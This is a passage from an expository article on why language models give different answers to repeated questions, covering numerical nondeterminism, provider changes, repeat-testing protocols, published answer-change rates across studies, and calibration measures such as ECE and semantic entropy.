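
The 1,000 Feynman texts were identical for their first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so a comparison of the texts would count this as a change even though the birthplaces are consistent. The lab doesn't report how many of the 80 texts disagreed about a fact.

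In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models at a temperature of zero on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. (NeurIPS 2025 lists the paper as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.) On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced diverging texts for over 90% of the problems, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 percentage point. The benchmark score was therefore fairly stable, but individual answers may have been less so, because a problem that turns wrong can offset another that turns right.

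The same model varied much more on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, and its solution length had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The abstract calls these "up to 9% variation" and a 9,000-token difference, which makes the spread between the best and worst set-ups sound smaller than it was.

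This is a reasoning model, which writes long working before it answers (up to 32,768 tokens in these tests), so an early change can have large effects later. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, had standard deviations of 1.7 points and 211 tokens on the same problems.

Most of the variation came from bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that models commonly run in. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic instead, the reasoning model's standard deviation on AIME'24 fell to zero, and only 2.2% of its MATH500 texts diverged. But 32-bit arithmetic doubles the memory and time required. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit and is almost as consistent.

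### How rounding flips a near-tie

Suppose the scores for "Sugeno" and "Yamasaki" are each the sum of three parts, and the computer keeps three digits after every addition.

| Name | Parts | Exact sum | Added left to right | Small parts added first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugeno | 10.0, 0.04, 0.04 | 10.08 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Yamasaki | 10.0, 0.06, −0.02 | 10.04 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

When the computer adds Sugeno's numbers from left to right, it rounds 10.0 + 0.04 back to 10.0, then does the same with the second 0.04. For Yamasaki, 10.0 + 0.06 rounds up to 10.1, and subtracting 0.02 leaves 10.08, which rounds to 10.1 again. At a temperature of zero, the model therefore names Yamasaki, but it would name Sugeno if the computer added the small parts first.

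The two runs differ only in the order of the sums, which mattered because the exact scores were so close. At a temperature of 1, scores of 10.08 and 10.04 give a 51/49 split between the two names. If Sugeno had scored 12, the order would not have changed the answer. A flip like this is therefore an accident of computation, but it is also evidence that the model's preference was slight.

Yuan and colleagues report a run in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead in the first run corresponds to a score difference of about 0.125, which is one rounding step in bfloat16 for scores between 16 and 32.

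Token probabilities make it possible to study rounding even when the text doesn't change. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each test prompt 50 times alongside varying other prompts, using several open models and four types of GPU. The scores moved by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. With two candidate tokens, a small change Δ in the difference between their scores changes the leading token's probability *p* by about

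$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The multiplier is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so the same rounding error has about 25 times as much effect at a tie as it does when *p* is 0.99.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the scores of the top two tokens must be for batching to change which one a model chooses. They compared a small Qwen model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, and in all 62 the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, a split of at most 51.2% to 48.8% between the two tokens. No choices changed when the model processed the same texts alone a second time, which suggests that batching caused the changes.

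That test used float16, which has finer steps than bfloat16. In bfloat16, a version of the model trained on school mathematics problems had a median gap of 0.125 at the flips (53% to 47%). The widest gap was 0.5 (62% to 38%), which is still not a strong preference.

Two tokens can be almost equally likely even when the model strongly favors one answer. For example, "Queens" and "New York City" can be two wordings of the same fact. In a long calculation, a near-tie between "know" and "have" might lead to different steps and then to a different result, although neither word has anything to do with the result. A flip is direct evidence of indecision about the answer only when the competing tokens belong to different answers.

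### Changes to the model or its servers

Two identical requests may also reach different models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them.

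The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would change between two test sessions a month apart about 7% of the time. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes, because two of the providers they asked didn't reply and two declined to give details. Nebius AI, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly.

Faults can also change answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

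Providers often offer dated versions of a model that are meant to stay fixed, but the quality of their answers may still vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift in its scores, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. The swing between high and low was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that providers use processing that takes less compute at busy times, but they have no direct evidence.

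The result needs to be repeated with other questions. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten scores would vary by about 0.08 through sampling alone. Each detected rhythm had an amplitude of only about 0.015.

The endpoint study tracked the same version of GPT-4o over the same months and detected no change. This is consistent with the rhythms, because its test compared one 24-hour average with the next, which would hide a daily cycle, and flagged only large jumps.

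### What can survive a reset

A fresh conversation can still start with more than the question. The memory features described earlier can add text, and so can a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user doesn't see and that often includes the date. If someone's birthday is on Tuesday, a model given the date can correctly state one age on Monday and another on Tuesday.

The operator can also change the system prompt without changing the model. In 2025, there were three incidents involving modified system prompts in the version of Grok on the social network X. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

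Web search and other tools create a bigger problem because they add outside material to the input. Hydari and Iqbal's list of things that can differ between runs includes retrieved documents, live databases, web pages, the clock and the set of available tools. Fixing the seed doesn't keep any of these the same.

Search can also make answers agree. If the model finds the same page in five conversations and copies a name from it each time, the answers match because the page stayed the same, and they reveal little about how the model would have answered without it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the material the model received and supplying it again in the next run.

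### How an uncertain model can look stable

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation and most of the evidence of uncertainty. A model that favors Sugeno 51 to 49 would name Sugeno nearly every time. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's float16 test, only 4.4% of even the closest ties, with scores less than 0.05 apart, flipped. Ten matching answers at temperature zero are closer to one observation than to ten, but they would still pass any of the mismatch thresholds in the previous section.

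Even the small variation that remains at temperature zero can disappear for technical reasons. In one bfloat16 test, batching changed the scores in more than half of the steps when the input was 256 tokens long, and in none when it was 512. Someone who tested only the longer input would conclude that the system was repeatable.

Studies disagree on the effect of batch size. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with smaller batches, Fu and colleagues saw more with larger ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no trend. A flip rate measured on one system may not hold on another.

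Other settings can hide uncertainty even at higher temperatures. Using the same random seed for every repeat makes the draws identical. A setting called top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With top-p at 0.75, a model that assigns 80% probability to Sugeno and 20% to Yamasaki will never output Yamasaki.

Stored responses are harder to spot. Some applications save a reply and return the same text when the question comes in again, without running the model again. Prompt caching, a common way to cut costs, reuses only the processing of the input, so the model still generates a new reply.

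### Should engineers make models deterministic?

Thinking Machines Lab treats unrepeatable output as a bug to fix. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) reply that identical output is the wrong goal, because a single output hides the distribution of answers. They report that one deterministic run per question misses rare but dangerous replies and failures that appear when the wording changes. They also find that methods that compare several lines of reasoning do worse when every line is the same. They would prefer engineers to keep the frequencies and meaning of answers stable.

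If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a test at a temperature of zero will probably never show it, but a set of 100 sampled answers has a 63% chance of including it at least once.

This is a good argument against judging a model by one run at a temperature of zero, but a weaker one against repeatable arithmetic, which works at any temperature. In SGLang's deterministic mode, users can attach a seed to each request. The software uses the seed to generate a random number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Each token keeps its usual chance of being picked, but the same input and seed always produce the same choice.

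A researcher could therefore ask the question with 100 seeds, publish the seeds, and let others with the same model, software and hardware reproduce all 100 answers. This would also serve Joshi and colleagues' goal, since the frequencies would no longer depend on server traffic. It is mainly practical for people who run their own models. Some commercial services accept a seed but, as Hydari and Iqbal note, may promise only to try to reproduce the answer, because their underlying systems can change.

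### A protocol for a clean repeat test

For most purposes, a clean test needs to keep the random sampling and remove or record everything else.

1. Send each repeat as a new request through the developer interface, with only the question and a fixed system prompt. In a consumer app, start a new chat with memory and personalisation off.
2. Turn off web search and other tools. If the question needs outside material, save it once and supply the same text every time.
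3. Choose a dated model version if the provider offers one. Record the provider, version, temperature, top-p, seed, system prompt, time and full reply. On private hardware, also record the number format, the batch size, and the type and number of GPUs.
4. Use the temperature that people will use in practice, and give each repeat a different seed. A run at zero is useful as a separate check on the servers.
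5. Spread the repeats over different hours and several days, and shuffle the order of the questions. Thirty requests in one minute may all meet the same server conditions, whereas three a day for ten days would show whether the timing matters.
6. Decide in advance which differences count as a mismatch, then compare the answers and ignore the wording.
7. Mix in control questions, and send them in every session.

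The controls should include a few easy questions with one short answer, which ought to stay the same. They should also include an open-ended request, such as a description of a city, for which the answers ought to vary. Nicholson got a different text almost every time at a temperature of 0.7, so identical descriptions would suggest a stored response or a repeated seed.

A third kind of control is sensitive to small changes in the model. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) look for prompts whose two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. They send random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keep those that produce different first tokens. On most services they tested, they found enough of these prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. Even a slight change to the model tends to break such ties, so a prompt that used to alternate between two tokens settles on one.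 Ordinary prompts are much less useful for this because their first token usually stays the same after a small change.

If answers to the control questions shift between sessions, the system has probably changed, and the sessions shouldn't be pooled. If those answers stay stable while answers to a test question vary, the most likely explanation is that the model gives more than one answer to that question.

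## How often models change their answers

Published rates of changed answers range from almost zero to nearly half. Much of this variation comes from which questions each study asked and what it counted as a change, so most of the figures need converting to a common measure before they can be compared. The most useful measure is the chance that two answers to the same question disagree.

### Exact repeats of judgements

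The simplest test is to have a model repeat a task. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided in file batches which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review, then repeated the whole procedure. The two runs disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%. Because the model kept a little under half of the records each time, two unrelated runs would have disagreed on about 49%. Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.83.

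These changes were not visible in the overall scores. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the first run kept 261 and the second kept 262. But the second run excluded 14 of the records the first had kept, and kept 15 that the first had excluded.

Changes can also cluster in a few questions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports repeated runs of GPT-5 on eight questions about each of two papers on microbes and cancer, with 240 responses per paper, or 30 per question. About 92% of the responses were stable for each paper, but on the first paper the answers to six of the eight questions never changed. All 18 deviating responses came from the other two questions, where an average of nine runs in 30 departed from the usual answer. Some of the instability was on points where experts also disagreed, as GPT-5 alternated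 between the expert consensus and a dissenting expert's answer on several multiple-choice questions.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to follow instructions, such as listing examples of a concept, and then had the same model judge whether its output met those instructions. To measure repeatability, they re-ran 200 cases five times each with identical prompts and settings. On average, 92.3% of a case's runs matched its most common outcome.

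This measure makes models look more stable than they are. With five runs and two possible outcomes, a case can't score below 60%, and coin tosses would average 69%. A four-to-one split scores 80% even though 40% of the pairs of runs disagree, and a three-to-two split scores 60% with 60% of pairs disagreeing. The average score of 92.3% implies that two runs of the same case disagreed between 12% and 15% of the time.

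Stability, the share of runs that gave a model's usual outcome, was 0.960 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.952 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.947 for GPT-5.2, 0.900 for GPT-5 and 0.825 for Mistral Large. These rankings rest on only 14 to 25 cases per model. Opus 4.5 departed from its usual outcome in 3 of 75 runs and GPT-5 in 7 of 70, too small a difference to rank one above the other. Outcomes never changed when a model assessed a correct answer with correct reasoning, but stability was 0.859 when it assessed an explanation it had deliberately left incomplete.

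In 34 of the 200 cases, the model's judgement usually contradicted its earlier output. These contradictions were a little less stable (0.876), but they still recurred in most runs.

### Survey answers and free text

Researchers also use models to predict how people would answer surveys. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, three models predicted how 340 real Americans answered two questions about vaccines, based on six facts about each person, such as age, education and party. Each model made every prediction ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly the same predictions every time, with alphas of 0.97 to 0.98 on both questions. GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent, with an alpha of 0.77 on confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety and 0.60 on whether vaccines are safe.

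On the second question, GPT-5.4-mini's predictions varied only about twice as much across repeats as Claude's in absolute terms. Repeats accounted for about 40% of the variance in GPT-5.4-mini's predictions and 3% of the variance in Claude's, but Claude's predictions had about six times as much variance overall. GPT-5.4-mini's most frequent prediction was "agree" or "strongly agree" for every respondent. Claude's predictions were stable but badly off. It predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

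Answers in free text are harder to compare. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3 the same 44 questions about one published paper eight times through its chat interface, each time in a new context window. They scored each pair of responses by cosine similarity, which here measures how much two texts overlap in topic. The one purely factual question scored 0.92. Questions asking what the paper did averaged 0.75, those asking for reasons 0.55, and those asking for an evaluation 0.59.

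A low similarity score may only mean that the model made different points, since a question about reasons has many acceptable answers. The same researchers also compared single responses from DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.59, only slightly below the 0.66 average for DeepSeek's repeated responses.

Text similarity scores can also be hard to interpret as a measure of changed answers. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) covers 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu. GPT-5's responses were more similar across reformulated prompts (0.962) than across exact repeats (0.932), and this was true for 13 of the 15 questions. Rewording a prompt adds another source of variation to the usual randomness, so it should normally make responses less similar. Either the reformulated prompts constrained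 the responses more tightly, or the score reflected something other than the answers.

| Task, with exact repeats | Model | Runs | Reported figure | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening records | GPT-5.4 | 2 | 91.7% agreement | 8% |
| Appraising two papers | GPT-5 | 30 | 92% stable | roughly 10% |
| Judging its own output | Ten models | 5 | 92.3% match the usual outcome | 12% to 15% |
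| Predicting survey answers | Three models | 10 | Alpha of 0.60 to 0.98 | Not calculable from alpha alone |
| Questions about a paper | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | Similarity of 0.55 to 0.92 | No equivalent |

Only the first three rows are comparable, and even those involve different tasks. They suggest that recent models reverse about one judgement in ten when asked again, and that a minority of questions account for most of the reversals.

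### When the wording changes

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded versions of 2,781 questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The models always output the most likely token, so any change in their answers came from the wording, apart from small rounding effects.

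GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions, following tips such as reordering the clauses or adopting a polite tone. A program discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining version asked for the same information, and a separate model checked that the original and the new version implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their judgements matched the pipeline's on 92% of GSM8K pairs and up to 98% of TruthfulQA pairs.

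That is good for a single pair but less reassuring for a whole set. GSM8K questions averaged 8.4 new versions each. If 7.6% of those versions changed the meaning, and the errors were independent, nearly half the questions would have at least one faulty version.

Faghih and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K analysis using only reworded questions that GPT-5 had also approved, which raised agreement with people to about 98%. The rate at which GPT-4.1's original answer differed from its majority answer fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, so faulty rewording may explain about a third of the original rate. For GPT-3.5, the rate was nearly the same in both analyses (12.7% and 12.8%).

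The table below gives two measures for five of the models. The first is the mismatch rate, the share of questions where the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all versions. The second is the share of questions where at least two versions got different results.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14%, 30% | 9%, 21% | 3%, 15% | 5%, 8% |
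| GPT-4o | 19%, 34% | 16%, 28% | 3%, 16% | 10%, 12% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16%, 33% | 17%, 36% | 14%, 34% | 12%, 24% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 22%, 47% | 23%, 39% | 11%, 32% | 12%, 21% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15%, 35% | 14%, 26% | 4%, 16% | 6%, 12% |

The second number is always higher because a single odd version is enough to raise it. It also grows with the number of versions, so it isn't comparable with the chance that two exact repeats disagree.

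On the two factual benchmarks, a "result" is one of three labels: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Switching from a wrong name to "I don't know" therefore counts as a change, but switching to a different wrong name does not. This matters a lot for weak models such as Qwen-3 1.7B, which got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right in any wording. At least 20 of its 22 points of mismatch therefore came from switches between a wrong answer and no answer. The abstract's description of models that "alternate between correct and incorrect answers" fits Qwen-3 1.7B poorly.

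Rewording can break a correct answer or rescue a wrong one. If *m* is the mismatch rate and Δ is the change in accuracy from the original wording to the majority answer, then as shares of all questions

$$\text{broken}\le\frac{m-\Delta}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{rescued}\le\frac{m+\Delta}{2}$$

After the TruthfulQA questions were reworded, GPT-4.1 lost at most 7% of the answers it had originally got right and corrected at most 17% of the rest. On SimpleQA, it lost at most 18% and corrected at most 11%. These are upper limits because some of the label changes are switches between wrong and unattempted. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA changed by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the label changed on 14% of the questions, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

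These limits apply to the majority answer. The rescue rate is much higher if a question counts as solved when any version gets a correct answer, and for some models this added about 30 percentage points to accuracy. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign of latent knowledge because they consider a lucky guess in free text very unlikely. That argument works for a model choosing among thousands of cities, but it is weaker for a model that alternates between two or three plausible names and has about nine chances to give the right one.

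They tried to recover the hidden knowledge by asking seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, with mixed results. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its wrong answers barely changed, which fits their explanation. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because it mostly stopped declining to answer.

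### How much of the change is in the scoring

Some apparent changes come from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring explains much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier researchers reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates with different instructions and answer formats, and always took the most likely token.

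The clearest case is Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A common scoring method ignores the model's written reply and compares the probabilities it gives to the answer options. With that method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model read the replies and marked them, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible with 12 templates and that standard deviation. It may be a slip for 1.7.)

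The scoring method also affected which models ranked highest. With the probability method, the rankings of four open models on ARC-Challenge had an average correlation of 0.30 between templates, compared with 0.92 when a model marked the answers. Rule-based marking can work just as well if it recognises equivalent answers. On MATH, where the rules treated different forms of the same expression as equal, rule-based and model marking gave similarly stable results.

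Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Their evidence is strong for average scores but weaker for individual questions. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Rigid scoring can't explain the 27% of questions with mixed results overall, because people did the marking.

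That is close to what Faghih and colleagues found, so the two papers conflict less than you would expect from their titles. Both found fairly steady averages, and both have data showing that individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues also avoided rigid matching on the factual questions by having four models mark the answers and accepting a label only when at least three agreed. Small marking errors can still add up across a set of versions.

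Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question, while Faghih and colleagues changed the wording of the question. Both tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, where at least one result differed on 12% of questions in the first study and 18% in the second. On competition mathematics the figures were 32% and 8%, so the instructions seem to have mattered more there than the wording, possibly because some templates led the model to write less working before its answer. The studies also used different samples of questions, and Hua and colleagues' sample contained only 50.

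### Opinions and self-descriptions

To study opinions, researchers usually borrow questionnaires from psychology. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values, asking each item separately. They ran every test with five random seeds at each model's default temperature, then measured the share of answers that stayed the same when they changed the item or the prompt.

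The smallest change replaced the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark. Most models kept at least 75% of their answers on average. Because the temperature was above zero, some of the answers that changed would probably have changed on an exact repeat too, so the share that changed is a rough guide to how often answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

When the items were reworded, most models' consistency stayed within the human range. Jung and colleagues set that range by having 150 Americans answer both versions of each test, and they counted a model as acceptable unless its consistency would have been an outlier among those people. This standard is lenient, although the people took both versions in one session and may have remembered some of their answers. On the racism test, the two smallest Gemma 3 models still fell below the range with every seed.

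Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" now ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with the same number attached to each option. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, little more than the roughly 17% expected from picking at random among the six options. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test. These were among the worst results, but most models fell well short of full consistency.

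If a model names two different winners of the same prize, at least one answer is normally wrong. On an opinion question, a change from "slightly agree" to "slightly disagree" need not be an error. The model's view may be near the middle of the scale, or the question may allow several reasonable positions. A change caused by the order of the options is a more serious problem, because it suggests that the score partly measures that order, which has no bearing on the opinion.

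Even stable answers may not predict how a model behaves. Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on sexism and racism tests with their behaviour in practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models with lower scores tended to show more of the corresponding bias in these tasks. One explanation they suggest is that blunt questionnaire items trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't.

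Results are even harder to interpret when the questions are about the model itself. If a model gives the same reply in 30 new conversations about whether it has experiences, it may be repeating a stock answer from training, but if its replies vary, the question may just allow many plausible answers. Researchers can control for this by asking equally open questions about something else, such as free will, the same number of times. Variation in the self-descriptions would need its own explanation only if it exceeded the variation in the other answers, and even then it wouldn't show whether the model was reporting on anything inside it.

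### Chat products and newer models

Most of these experiments used developer interfaces, but most people use chat products. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts through both between March and May 2026. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, asking each question five times, each in a new chat with memory off. They disabled web search where they could and told Gemini not to use it.

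In the chat products, two runs were on average 2.1 percentage points less likely to agree, and accuracy was 3.4 points lower. Two runs counted as agreeing if both were right or both were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Adding published copies of the products' system prompts, or changing the temperature and reasoning settings, did not reliably close the gap. The cause is unclear, partly because the companies don't reveal exactly which model answers in a chat. Answers probably vary more in everyday use, with memory and search switched on.

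Newer models change their answers less often than older ones, but mainly on questions that models now usually get right. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 12.7% for GPT-3.5 to 3.1% for GPT-4.1. On SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1 still got most questions wrong, it fell only from 21.8% to 13.9%. Larger Qwen-3 models were steadier than smaller ones, and letting them reason at length before answering made them steadier still. Pinhanez and colleagues also found that the larger models they tested gave the same answer nearly every time to most multiple-choice questions.

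Results from very recent models can still depend on the run. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested whether 14 models would reject 30 mechanics problems, each made impossible by a single changed value or assumption, such as a load that the beam couldn't carry. In the first runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two.

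In two comparisons, a newer version of a model rejected more of these problems than an older version, but when Yang and Wang repeated the test, only one of those differences appeared again. A single run of 30 problems therefore may not reliably show which version is better at rejecting them.

A model may also report a different result without changing its diagnosis. In their first runs, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. All 12 replies described the flaw, but 11 solved a corrected version and marked the original as "solved". If a model described the flaw again in its next run but marked one of those 11 problems "cannot solve", a program reading only the label would record a changed answer.

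## Whether the most frequent answer is the correct one

People who use a repeat test to judge accuracy usually treat an answer's frequency as a confidence score. If four of five replies name Sugeno, that answer scores 0.8. One question can't show whether the score is well calibrated, because Sugeno either won the prize or didn't. Checking calibration requires many questions with known answers.

### Measuring calibration

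The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the questions into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions ten times each, with these results:

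| Share of replies giving the top answer | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The ECE is (0.2 × 0.20) + (0.3 × 0.15) + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.135, so confidence and accuracy are 13.5 percentage points apart on average. This model is overconfident in every bin, but an equally underconfident model would have the same ECE, because the formula uses only the size of each gap. A model can also be perfectly accurate but badly calibrated. If its top answer is always right but makes up only 60% of the replies, its ECE is 0.4.

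Some of the overconfidence measured in a test with five or ten repeats comes from the small number of repeats. If a model picks evenly among four options, the top option will get 42% of ten replies on average, because one option usually leads by chance. That option is right only 25% of the time. With 100 replies, the top option's average share falls to about 30%.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a set of questions on which half of the answers were right. A method that reported 50% confidence every time was perfectly calibrated, with an ECE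 of 0.00, but its AUROC of 0.50 meant it was no use for deciding which answers to trust.

A model can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated. Suppose it reports 98% confidence in every right answer and 92% in every wrong one, and half of its answers are right. Its AUROC is 1, because a cut-off at 95% separates the two groups perfectly. But its average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 50%, so with both groups in one bin the ECE is 0.45. Good ranking is enough for someone who wants to send the most doubtful tenth of answers to an expert, but releasing answers with at least a 90% chance of being right requires calibration too.

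The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a perfect score is 0. In the simulation, the method that always reported 50% had a Brier score of 0.25.

### OpenAI's 100-repeat test

The Rosenblatt question comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, grouped answers whose text matched, and compared how often the most frequent answer appeared with how often it was correct.

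Accuracy rose with answer frequency in every model Wei and colleagues tested. o1-preview was the best calibrated. Its accuracy roughly equalled its answer frequency, although it got only 42.7% of the questions right overall. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones, with o1-preview ahead of o1-mini and GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o-mini. When the models were asked to state their confidence as a percentage, accuracy also rose with stated confidence, but the models consistently overstated their confidence.

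Three features of the test affect how well calibrated a model can appear. Text matching counts "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" as different answers, which lowers the top answer's share and makes an overconfident model look better calibrated. The choice of questions has the opposite effect, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. GPT-4o is therefore probably less accurate at a given answer frequency on SimpleQA than on ordinary questions. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions or reference answers are faulty, so even an ideal model could look slightly overconfident at the highest answer frequencies.

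### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy avoids the text-matching problem by measuring how widely answers spread over different meanings. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A second model usually makes this judgement.
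3. Find the share of answers in each group, *p*(*c*), and compute the entropy of those shares:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Suppose the ten replies to the Rosenblatt question are all worded differently, but six name Sugeno, three name Yamasaki and one names a third person. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Without the grouping step, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30, the same as if each reply had named a different person. If all ten replies named Sugeno, the semantic entropy would be zero however much the wording varied.

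Entropy depends on the whole spread of answers, whereas answer frequency depends only on the largest group. If five of ten replies name Sugeno and the other five all name Yamasaki, the entropy is 0.69. If the other five name five different people, it is 1.50. The frequency of Sugeno is 0.5 in both cases. Entropy can rank answers, but converting a value such as 0.90 into a probability that the answer is right requires a set of labelled questions.

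The entailment rule is also strict. "Queens, New York" entails "New York City", but not vice versa, so the two compatible birthplaces in the Feynman experiment would form separate groups.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024). Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. Grouping by meaning helped, but semantic entropy still ranked about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers the wrong way round. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They aimed to catch wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one reply to the next, so the method misses a wrong answer that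 the model gives every time, because its entropy is zero.

The later tests below keep the sampling step, and most also group the answers, but they use the share of answers in the largest group instead of the entropy. A share lies between 0 and 1, so researchers can compare it directly with accuracy.

### Frequency, token probabilities and stated confidence

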